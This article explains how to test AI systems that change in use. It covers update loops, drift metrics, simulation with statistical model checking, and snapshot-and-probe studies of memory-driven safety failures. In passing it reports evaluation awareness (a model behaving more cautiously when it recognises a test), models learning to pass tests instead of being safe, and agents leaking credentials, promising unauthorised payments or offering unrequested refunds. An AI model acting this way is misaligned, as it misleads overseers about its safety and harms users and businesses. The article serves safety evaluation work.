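# Testing adaptive AI systems before and during use: simulated futures, replay of past data and red-team exercises

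## What an adaptive system is and why a test result expires

An adaptive AI system is one whose later behaviour depends on changes that it makes to itself, or that other software makes to it automatically, based on data it encounters in use. One example is a coding assistant that writes down a project's conventions and consults them the following week. Another is a language model that an automatic process retrains on its users' reactions. Most AI evaluation methods assume that the version tested is the version people will use, but an adaptive system can come to differ from the tested version without anyone deciding to release a new one. Developers can respond by simulating the changes the system might undergo, replaying recorded events through a new version, or assigning people and programs to attack it.

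Terms vary between fields. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration use "adaptive" only for models that change in distinct, versioned steps, and call a model "continually learning" if it updates with every new sample or task. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) call an agent (a model that acts through tools) "self-evolving" if its updates happen inside its own running loop. The broader definition covers both stepwise and continuous change, as long as the change comes automatically from use.

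### The update loop

A hypothetical shop has a support assistant, a language model with access to the order system, that handles 10,000 conversations a day. Each night, a program uses that day's conversations and customer ratings to rewrite the assistant's handling notes, which advise it on matters such as when to offer a replacement. The assistant works from the new notes the next morning. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, never change.

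One formula describes this shop and any other adaptive system:

$$s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t, a_t, f_t)$$

The state $s_t$ is everything the system carries forward and can change. The input $x_t$ is what arrives at step $t$, the action $a_t$ is what the system does in response, and the feedback $f_t$ is the signal it gets back. The update rule $U$ computes the next state from these four. For the shop, $t$ counts days, $s_t$ is the notes in force that day, $x_t$ is the customers' messages, $a_t$ is the assistant's replies and refunds, $f_t$ is the ratings, and $U$ is the program that rewrites the notes. The same formula describes a system that updates after every conversation, with each step lasting one conversation instead of a day.

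*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same formula, $\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r)$, where the trajectory $\tau$ combines inputs and actions, and $r$ is feedback from the environment or from the agent's criticism of its own work. Neither formula requires $U$ to be deterministic. A language model that rewrites the notes twice from the same records may well produce two different documents, so a tester has to treat $U$ as giving a range of possible next states, some more likely than others.

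Both groups divide the state into weights, memory, tools and procedures, under slightly different names. Weights change when a system trains on its own experience. In Absolute-Zero, a method that Shao and colleagues examined, a single model alternately invents and solves coding tasks, and learns from the results. Memory holds records for later use, such as a service agent's past cases and the ratings they received. Tools are programs the system can run. An agent may write a script for one job and keep it for the next, or import code from a public repository, including any back door in it. Procedures specify how the work is done, and the AFlow framework changes them by searching possible workflows for one that scores well when run.

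These categories can overlap. The shop's handling notes, for example, are stored in memory but work as procedures because the assistant follows them. Chen and colleagues think such changes of role matter, because the same content can be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it becomes a workflow rule. If a customer mentions that the shop "always refunds postage", the claim affects one conversation, but the same sentence in the notes would affect 10,000 conversations a day.

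Chen and colleagues also break the update rule into smaller steps. After the system has acted and received feedback, a proposal mechanism produces candidate updates, which are new states not yet in use. A selection rule picks one or none of them, based on how useful each is estimated to be and whether it is authorised. The last step commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the chosen update. The convenient time to test is between proposal and commitment, when the new state already exists but nobody depends on it. The survey also warns that an update's local success shows it is useful but does not authorise applying it everywhere.

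### How evaluations lose their validity

A frozen model's test result usually holds until the next version, which can be tested in turn. The developer trains the model and stops changing it before testing and releasing it. A frozen language model that samples its words can still respond differently to the same question. The medical term "locked" is stricter and means that the same input always produces the same result. Even a locked model's test result can become outdated, because, as Burgon and colleagues note, these models may lose accuracy over time as the clinic and its inputs change.

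*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes what happens when the model changes too. Its example is CodeBot, an imagined coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. A government institute tests model M and reports on it. The versions people then use are M′, M″ and so on, each a little further from the model in the report.

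The essay describes three ways the report could become wrong without an attacker. CodeBot may learn exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, so that the finding of limited capability no longer holds. It may also refuse less readily, because many users who argue with a refusal turn out to have a legitimate purpose, and a model that learns from user satisfaction will learn to give in. Or it may learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

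The Oxford group concludes from this that an evaluation of a learning system has a "half-life". The term is a metaphor, and nobody has measured a general rate of decay. How long a result stays valid depends on the update rule and on what the system encounters. One bad rewrite of the shop's notes could invalidate last week's test result overnight. A year of rewrites that only corrected opening hours would barely affect it.

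According to the essay, the problem with continuous testing as a remedy is that the tests become part of the experience from which the model learns, and it may learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. This is a real danger where test conversations enter the same update process as ordinary ones. A tester can avoid this direct route by questioning a separate frozen copy whose answers never reach the live system, but using test scores to choose among updates still creates some pressure to pass the tests.

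The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative limits its argument to changed weights and excludes stored memory, because a harmful document can be deleted but no reliable method exists for removing a harmful pattern from the weights. New learning may also overwrite safety training, which is stored in the same weights. This distinction is largely right for repair but wrong for deciding how long a test stays valid, since changes in memory alone can change behaviour. The shop's assistant has fixed weights, yet a test with Monday's notes does not cover how it behaves with Friday's. Shao and colleagues observed a coding agent refuse fewer harmful requests after only its memory had grown. Deleting a stored item may also not be enough, because the item can shape others before anyone notices it, and Chen and colleagues found little evidence in the literature on repairing those later items. In the shop,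 a bad rule from Monday night may survive in Tuesday's notes in different words.

### Which systems adapt in late 2026

Memory matters in practice because most deployed systems now change through their memory and procedures. A frontier model's weights stay frozen once it is in use, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. What looks like recollection comes from a separate store that the model reads.

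Dots, the always-on personal agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, are the newest mass-market example of an adaptive system. They learn from users' feedback and carry context between channels, for instance from ChatGPT to Slack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide, promising in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they "learn what matters to you".

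Programmers have had a similar feature for longer. GitHub's March 2026 notice, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, describes agents that store facts about a code repository and reuse them. The feature also stores users' preferences, and one Copilot tool can use facts recorded by another. Each repository fact cites the code that supports it, and Copilot checks the citation before relying on the fact. According to GitHub's documentation, entries are deleted after 28 days without use, so the system's stored state can change even in a month when it learns nothing.

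The deployed system most like the invented shop is "dreaming", which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 as a research preview for agents on its platform. A scheduled process reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the agents' memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that developers can either allow automatic updates or review each change before it takes effect. The process can read up to 100 past sessions and writes a new memory without changing the original, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*.

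Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, goes further and edits its own procedures. It creates, rewrites and deletes "skills" (written instructions that can include scripts), for example after a user corrects its approach. By default it makes these changes without approval, but Nous Research's *Skills System* documents an optional setting that holds each change until a person approves it.

Some systems also change their weights during use, though this is rarer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding tool Cursor has retrained its Composer model on user responses and released new versions as often as every five hours. Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The startup Trajectory sells automatic retraining of open models from product feedback, and Inc.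 Russia lists the legal-software company Harvey among its clients. Both cases fit the guess in Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* that learning in the weights will be adopted first in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback.

In a paper of 16 November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues went further and had a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, as The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out, so the gains did not build on one another as they would in a running loop.

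### Testing the update rule with its inputs

Writing out two days of the shop's loop shows why a test of the first state says so little about later ones:

$$s_2 = U\big(U(s_0, x_0, a_0, f_0),\ x_1, a_1, f_1\big)$$

Only $s_0$ exists when the shop tests before launch. Everything after it depends on the update rule and on the history of inputs, actions and feedback. If the shop tests once a quarter, about 90 rewrites and 900,000 conversations pass between one test and the next. What its managers would like to know is the chance that the notes turn bad at some point in that time. Let $B$ be the set of states they would not accept, such as notes that lead the assistant to refund people who never asked. Over $T$ days the risk is

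$$R_T = \Pr_{H \sim P}\left[\, s_t \in B \text{ for some } t \le T \,\right]$$

where $H$ is one possible history and $P$ describes how likely each history is. The risk belongs to $U$ and $P$ jointly. A rule that keeps whatever earns high ratings does little harm if customers reward accuracy. If they reward generosity, the same rule produces the service agent that Shao and colleagues describe, which associates refunds with positive feedback and starts to offer them unprompted.

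The tester also cannot treat $P$ as fixed, because the assistant's actions depend on its notes and customers respond to those actions. An assistant that refunds easily will attract people looking for refunds, and their messages and grateful ratings will influence the next rewrite of its notes.

### Snapshots, gates and drift

A snapshot is a frozen copy of the state at one moment. The shop can save each night's notes together with the model version and question that copy repeatedly without altering it. A gate is a test that a candidate update must pass before it goes into use. The approval setting in Hermes Agent is a gate where a person decides whether an update passes. The original that dreaming leaves unchanged can serve as a snapshot to return to.

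Drift is gradual change, either in the system's behaviour across updates or in the inputs it receives, and the word is of little use unless the speaker says which. For behaviour, *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple measure:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x) \,\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a human or authorising an action. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of requests. The tester estimates $D$ on a probe set, a fixed set of inputs given to each successive snapshot. Suppose the shop's probe set has 500 questions and last night's rewrite changed the outcome on 10 of them. Then $D$ is about 0.02, and if the probe set resembles real traffic, about 200 of the day's 10,000 conversations would now have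 a different type of outcome.

A value above zero is not necessarily a failure, since the rewrite may have fixed 10 mistakes, but the shop can use it to identify which cases to read. $D$ also does not detect changes in the content of an answer. If the assistant used to quote a 30-day return period and now quotes 60 days, it has "answered" both times and $D$ stays at zero. *RADE* therefore pairs the statistic with separate scoring of correctness.

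Comparing only neighbouring versions has a further weakness. The change between the first version and the last can be as large as the sum of the nightly changes:

$$D_{0,T} \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D_{t,t+1}$$

If each nightly rewrite changes the outcome of 1% of requests, a month of rewrites could change the outcome of 30% of them, or of almost none if the changes cancel out. No single night's change would look alarming in either case. The shop therefore needs to compare each candidate with the last version it fully tested as well as with yesterday's. The Oxford group's proposed "drift bounds" use the same comparison. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and exceeding that distance would trigger a new evaluation.

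Test sets change as well, and a rising score may come from easier questions. Write $A(v,d)$ for the score of version $v$ on test set $d$. The rise from an old pair to a new pair splits into two parts:

$$A(1,1) - A(0,0) = \big[A(1,1) - A(0,1)\big] + \big[A(0,1) - A(0,0)\big]$$

Burgon and colleagues call the first bracket "learning", the gain from the new version on the same questions. The second bracket is the effect of the new questions on the old version (their measure "potential" is this quantity with its sign reversed). In their toy example, two systems both improve from 0.6 to 0.8, but in one of them the old version would also have scored 0.8 on the new data, so the update contributed nothing. Computing the split requires a saved copy of the old version. *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for evaluating personal agents, likewise requires any claim of learning to be based on comparing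 the versions before and after the update on independent tasks. Under the proposal, if test data has leaked into the agent's experience, evaluators should report that they cannot attribute the gain.

Snapshots and gates give a tester something to measure, but the tester still has to choose what to run through them. In a simulation, the shop would run the update rule on invented or resampled conversations to try to find out what its notes might become after three months of customers who reward generosity. In a replay, it would estimate how tonight's candidate notes would have handled last Tuesday's real conversations, which is difficult because those customers were answering the old assistant. In a red-team exercise, it would give people or programs the access that a fraudster has and count how many conversations they need to get a refund rule they made up into the notes.

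## Simulating a proposed change before applying it

Self-adaptive software reconfigures itself when conditions change. A cloud platform adds capacity as demand rises, a sensor network reroutes messages around interference, and a web service switches suppliers when the current one becomes unreliable. These systems usually change a setting without learning anything new, so a program can often list every possible next state, simulate each one and apply the best. This problem is easier than the shop's, and engineers have worked on it for longer.

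### The adaptation loop and the runtime model

In a self-adaptive system, a managing system observes and adjusts a managed system, which does the work users care about. Most managing systems follow a loop called MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, with shared knowledge), which *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) still uses to sort research on language models in this field. The monitor collects measurements. The analyser determines whether anything needs to change and estimates what each alternative would do. The planner picks an alternative and works out the steps, and the executor carries them out. These four stages make up the update rule $U$. The alternatives are candidate updates, and the gate sits between analysis and execution.

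The shared knowledge includes a runtime model, a live description of the system and its surroundings. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015) explain in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that a change in the system can update the model and an edit to the model can change the system. The reason they give for leaving some tests until the system is running is that many quantities that are open during development have definite values by then. For example, a designer has to consider every level of radio interference that might occur, but a running network can start from the level it measured a few minutes ago.

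### Choosing among simulated configurations

Weyns and Iftikhar (2019), in *ActivFORMS*, illustrate the procedure with an imagined health service. Patients' devices send readings to a medical service, which can change a prescription or raise an alarm. Several providers offer each component, with different failure rates and prices. The managing system has to keep the failure rate below a limit at the lowest cost, and it works as follows:

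1. The analyser lists the configurations, in this case every combination of providers.
2. It fills the runtime model with recent measurements, such as how often patients press the panic button.
3. It simulates each configuration many times and records the estimated failure rate and cost.
4. The planner discards every configuration whose failure rate is above the limit and picks the cheapest of the rest.
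5. The executor applies that choice. If nothing passes, or time runs out, it can apply a fail-safe configuration that the designers chose beforehand.
6. The monitor measures the result, and the next round starts from the new measurements.

If $C$ is the list of configurations, $\hat p(c)$ the estimated failure rate of configuration $c$, $\hat k(c)$ its estimated cost and $\theta$ the limit, the planner's choice is

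$$c^* = \arg\min_{c \in C} \hat k(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat p(c) \le \theta$$

The last step of the procedure is easy to do badly. A managing system can confirm that the new settings are in force without checking whether its forecast was right. To check the forecast, it has to store the predicted failure rate and compare it with the measured one.

### How many runs are enough

Step 3 is called statistical model checking when it comes with an error guarantee. The checker runs many random simulations of a model, counts how often a requirement fails, and reports an estimate of the failure probability with a margin of error and a confidence level.

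Let $p$ be the probability of failure in the model and $\hat p$ the share of $n$ independent runs that failed. By an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959, the chance that $\hat p$ is too high by $e$ or more is at most $\exp(-2ne^2)$. The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so

$$\Pr\left(|\hat p - p| \ge e\right) \le 2\exp(-2ne^2)$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable chance of error $d$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of runs:

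$$n = \frac{\ln(2/d)}{2e^2}$$

For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, $e$ and $d$ are both 0.05. The numerator is $\ln 40 \approx 3.69$ and the denominator is 0.005, which gives 738 runs after rounding up. A margin of one point needs 18,445 runs, about 25 times as many, because $e$ is squared. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% at the five-point margin increases the number much less, from 738 to 1,060.

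Suppose the shop could simulate its customers and wanted to know how often tonight's candidate notes would lead to an unrequested refund. With 738 simulated conversations, its estimate could be off by five percentage points, which is equivalent to 500 real conversations a day. To reduce that error to 100 conversations a day, it would need 18,445 simulated conversations, nearly twice its daily traffic.

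The formula is more cautious than necessary. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution and needs at most 9,701 runs for the one-point margin. The interval is even narrower when failures are rare. If none of 738 runs fails, the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.5%, a tenth of the simple formula's margin.

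Many tools' guarantees are weaker than advertised. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of current statistical model checkers and found that only two of the ten that aim for a chosen margin of error used a sound method. Several tools recompute the confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This rule can stop on a misleading sample because the interval's width depends on the results so far. Estimates of averages are even riskier. In a model whose average depended on a rare but very large outcome, the textbook 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

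Picking the best of many candidates introduces another error, because the winner may have had lucky runs. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) compares this to repeating a coin-tossing experiment a million times and keeping only the series with the most heads, which would make a fair coin look biased. One remedy is to divide $d$ by the number of candidates. With 216 candidates and a five-point margin, this raises the number of runs needed for each candidate from 738 to 1,813. It usually takes fewer runs to choose first, then simulate the winner another 738 times and estimate its failure rate from only the new runs.

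### DeltaIoT: a test on a working network

Weyns and Iftikhar tried the procedure on DeltaIoT, a network of 15 battery-powered radio sensors on the KU Leuven campus that monitor temperature, occupancy and access to laboratories. Distant sensors relay their packets to a gateway through nearer ones. Stronger transmission loses fewer packets but drains the batteries faster, and interference and traffic vary during the day. Every 9.5 minutes, the managing system could change the sensors' transmission power and how they divided packets between neighbours. With six possible divisions at each of three branching points, it had 216 configurations to compare.

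The network had to keep average packet loss below 10% over 12 hours while using as little energy as possible. Each simulated run for packet loss followed one packet until it reached the gateway or was lost. The researchers wanted to estimate packet loss to within one percentage point at 90% confidence. By the formula, this would take 14,979 runs per configuration, though their tool, Uppaal-SMC, stops earlier when it can. Estimating energy use took only 30 runs per configuration.

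They compared this with two alternatives on the physical network. One was the common practice of transmitting at full power and sending duplicate packets by every route. The other used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities by working through all of a model's states instead of sampling them.

| Method | Mean packet loss | Mean energy use (coulombs) | Mean time to adapt | Configurations checked |
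|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power, duplicate packets | 2.6% | 17.2 | none | none |
| Simulation | 4.9% | 12.5 | 37 seconds | 216 |
| Exhaustive checking | 6.1% | 13.3 | 8 minutes | about 8 |

Choosing configurations by simulation met the packet-loss requirement with 27% less energy than running at full power. Exhaustive checking gives more exact answers, but it ran out of time after about 8 of the 216 configurations, so rough estimates for all of them were more useful than precise estimates for a few. The difference in energy use between the two methods is small enough that changing radio conditions may explain part of it, but those conditions are much less likely to explain the saving over full power.

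Timings from a separate simulation experiment match the formula quite well. Narrowing the margin from five points to one raised the time to check a configuration from 8.4 to 204 milliseconds, an increase by a factor of 24, compared with 25 under the formula. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% increased the time only from 8.4 to 14.5 milliseconds.

The safety margin can be thin. In one decision in the study, the system switched from a configuration that was losing 11.3% of packets to one with a predicted loss of 9.5%. With an error of one percentage point, the true loss could have been 10.5%. A stricter gate would accept a configuration only if the predicted loss plus the error was within the threshold ($\hat p + e \le \theta$), but it would also reject some configurations that were good enough.

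Checking such a forecast against measurements also takes time. The 15 sensors send at most 150 packets per cycle. If each packet is lost independently with probability 9.5%, the measured loss will typically vary by about 2.4 percentage points from cycle to cycle by chance, so one bad reading is only weak evidence against the forecast. Averaged over the 76 cycles in 12 hours, the typical chance variation falls to about 0.3 points. A lasting gap of one point between predicted and measured loss would then be good evidence that the model was wrong.

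The simulations could also rule out a configuration only if it broke a written requirement. At first there was no limit on delay, and packets waited in the network for an average of 18.6% of a cycle. When the researchers added a limit of 5% while the system was running, the delay fell to almost nothing, packet loss rose from 5.8% to 7.1%, and energy use barely changed. The system could have kept delays short from the start if the requirement had been there. The shop could make the same mistake if it simulated refunds and ratings but forgot to check whether the assistant tells customers the truth.

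### Testing the loop with injected failures

Simulating candidate changes assumes that the adaptation loop works. A faulty analyser may miss a problem, and a faulty planner may choose a repair that makes it worse. In *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models*, Hänsel, Vogel and Giese (2018) test the analysis and planning logic with mRUBiS, a simulated online marketplace where each seller's shop consists of 18 software components.

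The simulator damages the runtime model, for example by deleting a component, changing its status or making it produce errors. The real analysis and planning code then examines the model and edits it to repair the damage. The simulator calculates the repair's effects, such as new response times. Before injecting another failure, it checks that no component is missing, that every component has the connections it needs, and that the repair added and removed components in a permitted way. Because the simulator takes the place of the marketplace, developers can test the repair code before the rest of the software exists.

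Testers can also give the code a single damaged model and compare its output with the correct repair. This makes a fault easy to locate but misses errors that build up over several rounds. To catch those, Hänsel and colleagues run the loop repeatedly and check the whole sequence against a rule, such as a limit on how many steps a violation may last. They propose later applying the same rules to the live system and checking whether the simulator could have produced the sequences recorded there. A recorded sequence that the simulator could not have produced exposes a gap in the simulator. If that sequence also causes a failure, it becomes a new test.

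The simulator helped researchers and students find faults in their repair code, though the paper gives no count. The simulator's randomness and basic logs made interesting failures hard to reproduce. Saving the random seed and every intermediate model would largely solve this for ordinary code. If the planner calls a language model, the tester would also have to save that language model's answers.

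Testers cannot always specify the correct repair in advance. In *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms*, Eberhardinger, Anders and colleagues (2016) consider software that sorts power plants into groups as weather and demand change. Nobody can list the best grouping for every condition, so they check constraints that any valid grouping must satisfy, such as that each plant belongs to exactly one group. They also warn that one adaptive mechanism can hide another's mistakes. If the grouping is poor, the plants may compensate at high cost, and a test that checks only whether supply meets demand will pass. They therefore test each algorithm separately and inspect its intermediate results.

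### When a language model writes the candidates

DeltaIoT chose from a fixed set of options. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had language models write new candidate plans and used a model checker to decide which to accept. In their main test, a simulated robot must visit three places on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. The robot must reach each place with probability at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on each leg with probability at least 0.7.

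The language model writes an ordered list of rules, such as "take any move that brings you closer and cannot slip into the obstacle's path". PRISM calculates the worst-case probabilities on a few small training maps. The language model then receives a report of where its rules failed and revises them. Before each run on a new map, the managing system checks its current rules against an exact model of that map. If they fail, it tries the other rule lists in its library, and it asks for a new one only if those fail too. In one example, the current list reached 0.793, below the required 0.8, so the system rejected it and generated a replacement that reached 0.822.

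Rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91% of 42 random test maps and 89% of a second set with regular layouts, although most of these maps were larger than any in training. Before revision, the model's first attempts passed on only 76% and 43%. The best conventional learning method reached 77% and 60%. On a version of Pac-Man with games of 50 or 100 moves, no method produced rules that passed, and the gate rejected them all as intended. The requirement at 50 moves was very strict, allowing a probability of being caught only 0.009 above the lowest achievable.

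Checking a stored rule list took a median of 2.7 seconds and generating a new one took 808 seconds, so the approach is worthwhile only if the system can reuse its rules. In sequences of 36 runs, three rule lists written in advance covered 30 or 31 runs. New lists raised the total to 34 or 35, and the system postponed the remaining one or two.

Nobody has to trust the language model in this design, because a bad rule list fails the check and never reaches the robot. However, the check requires rules in a formal language that PRISM can read and an exact model of every map, and the guarantee holds only as far as that model is correct. The shop's notes are in ordinary English, and it has no exact model that would give, for example, the probability that a customer will argue.

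Other groups have combined language models with digital twins, which are simulations kept in sync with a particular physical system. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents try different process settings in a twin and select the most effective. The published example shows four simulation runs, which is enough to demonstrate that the connection works but not to measure how often the agents choose well. *Continuously Updating Digital Twins using Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as the twin itself. Conventional twins fix the possible states and actions at design time, whereas a language model can take in a new kind of event from a written description, although its errors as a simulator are harder to find.

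### Where the method breaks

The margin $e$ measures the distance between the estimate and the model's failure rate. What the operator cares about is the real failure rate, which may be different:

$$|\hat p - p_{\text{real}}| \le |\hat p - p_{\text{model}}| + |p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{real}}|$$

More runs shrink the first term on the right but don't change the second. If a model of the shop's customers sets the rate of unrequested refunds at 1% and the real rate is 6%, 18,445 runs will produce a precise but wrong estimate. Only measurements from real use can reveal the gap. DeltaIoT had an advantage because the network measures its own interference and traffic every few minutes, and radio noise does not react to the settings the system chooses. Weyns and Iftikhar exclude systems whose participants pursue their own goals, as the shop's customers do.

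The number of configurations also grows quickly, from 216 in DeltaIoT with 15 sensors to 7,776 with 25. Simulating them all at the original precision would take about 26 minutes, but only 8 minutes are available. Loosening both the packet-loss margin, to five points, and the energy precision cuts this to six and a half minutes. *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (2022) instead trains a neural network to select the configurations worth simulating, in a version of DeltaIoT with more than 4,000 configurations. This saves time, but a good configuration that the network wrongly rejects is never simulated, and the quality of each configuration changes from cycle to cycle. The operator therefore needs to simulate a random sample of the rejected configurations from time to time.

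Simulations can also be too slow. If conditions change before they finish, the results describe a situation that has passed. Rare failures make this problem worse because finding them takes more runs. A disaster that happens once in 100,000 runs will probably not appear in 18,445, and Weyns and Iftikhar leave such events out of their method.

The procedure depends on a list of possible changes, which nobody can write in full for a learning system. Nobody can list every set of handling notes that the shop's program might write, for example. The shop can still wait for tonight's candidate and simulate only that one, as Arya's system does with its rule lists, but it then has to decide which situations to simulate. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, point out that real use often includes situations the designers left out. They recommend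 keeping old test cases and searching for harder ones as the system improves. This helps with situations that somebody has met or that a search can find, but it cannot show that the tests cover every situation.

A learning system's changes also last longer. DeltaIoT can replace a poor configuration after 9.5 minutes, and the next choice starts from fresh measurements. The shop's notes carry over into later rewrites, so a candidate can pass every simulated conversation today and still lead to bad notes three weeks later. To catch that, the shop has to simulate many consecutive nights of rewriting.

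## Running a learning agent forward through simulated months

To simulate three months of the shop's nightly rewriting, a tester runs the update rule and stops at intervals to examine how the assistant has changed.

### The snapshot-and-probe protocol

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a stream of tasks, such as 90 days of customer conversations.
2. Start the agent from a known state and let it work through the stream with its update rule switched on.
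3. Save a snapshot of the state at chosen points, for instance after nights 1, 3, 10, 30, 60 and 90.
4. Load each snapshot into a separate copy of the agent, switch off updating, and give the copy the same probe set every time.
5. Give the probe set to a copy that runs on the same model but never adapted.
6. Repeat the run with different random choices and different streams.

Updating is switched off in step 4 so that the agent doesn't learn from the test. Suppose the shop asks on night 10 what the assistant would do for an angry customer who never mentions a refund. If that exchange enters the day's records, the rewriting program may produce a rule about it, and the night-30 test would then measure an assistant trained partly on the night-10 test.

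In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep test questions out of the original long coding session by copying it at a given step, asking the question in the copy, and then discarding the copy. They used this method at 12 points in one session of 9,643 agent steps. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) also hide the safety scores from the agent, because feedback on a safety test could teach it to pass.

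The tester also has to know what caused the agent's behaviour on the probe to change. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start every task in a new container with a new conversation and carry over only the agent's library of skills. Any later change in behaviour must come through that library, and they can look up which skill the agent retrieved.

A copy with no memory is the natural comparison for the adapted agent, but it both lacks the stored content and has a shorter prompt, and prompt length alone can change a model's answers. Ding and colleagues therefore compare each real session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. A model that declines to name a favourite programming language in a fresh chat may answer "Python" after hours of debugging, but it does not do so after the filler. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely a model keeps to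 its usual assistant manner, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.3 points.

This drift had often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. Early snapshots should therefore be close together. A tester who first looked on night 30 could mistake a change from night 2 for the assistant's normal behaviour.

### Memory or a changing inbox?

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, show what goes wrong without the comparison copy. They ran an email agent through one employee's mailbox from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The mailbox held 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. They counted unsafe replies, such as leaks of private information and promises the agent had no authority to make.

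The agents with memory did worse overall, but the rise in their running total over time could not be attributed to memory, because the total also rose for the agents without it. A running total can only go up, and more emails arrived and their topics became more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

The researchers then held the test questions fixed. For each memory design and each length of history, they reset the agent, replayed the first $\ell$ interactions to build its memory, and put the same 40 probes to it in read-only mode. They repeated this every 200 interactions. The same model also answered each probe without memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. The rate is

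$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{T}} U(x, \ell)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the probe set and $U(x,\ell)$ is 1 if probe $x$ produces a memory-induced violation after $\ell$ interactions, and 0 otherwise. If 12 of the 40 probes do so, $q(\ell)$ is 0.3.

Two of the three scenarios were synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient stories and one for a university registrar whose students often had similar names or circumstances. The third used Enron mailboxes. No message in the synthetic streams was an attack. In a typical failure, one legitimate email gave an employee's severance pay as £15,000 and another gave a second employee's as £25,000. In the agent's memory, these became a range for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

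Across eight memory designs, the rate typically rose as the history grew. It rose most for designs that searched widely through old material, reaching about 0.3 to 0.5 on the synthetic streams. For a short-term memory that favoured recent messages, it stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron data were lower, but the upward trend was the same and the ranking of designs was similar. Designs that often retrieved summaries also tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text, because a summary can merge facts from people who should have been kept separate.

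The rise could have come from the amount of stored material or from the order in which it arrived. To separate these, the researchers first shuffled the history in blocks of 50 interactions and then shuffled every interaction individually. The rate still trended upward after both shuffles. One design, which arranges memories in a tree, had a much lower rate after the full shuffle, so order mattered for that design, but the amount of stored material explained most of the effect.

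These rates do not predict how often an agent will fail in use, because the main probe set was deliberately made up of harmless inputs that had caused at least one memory design to fail in a pilot run. A randomly chosen set showed the same upward trend at lower rates. If the shop measured 0.4 on probes selected for difficulty, it should not expect 4,000 bad conversations a day.

The automated judge inflated the rates further. A person checked 855 pairs of answers and agreed with only 81 of the 161 that the judge had labelled as memory-induced violations, but found none that it had missed. For the registrar, the person agreed with only 29% of the judge's violation labels. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these mistakes raise the rate equally at every length of history and so cannot create a trend. That is plausible for most of them, but one common mistake was to treat a student's own records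 as a leak about somebody else, and a fuller memory gives the judge more chances to make it. Counting the judge's errors separately at each length would show whether they contribute to the trend.

In a further experiment, the researchers planted unique strings as credentials in the files of OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work inside a user's computer. This experiment needed no judge, because a violation occurred whenever a string appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in its log of tool calls. As the researchers filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer work, the violation rate rose in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. With 20 probes, those rates mean two failures and six, so comparisons of particular models rest on very few cases. The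 rise in all seven combinations is better evidence than those comparisons, although every combination faced the same 20 probes.

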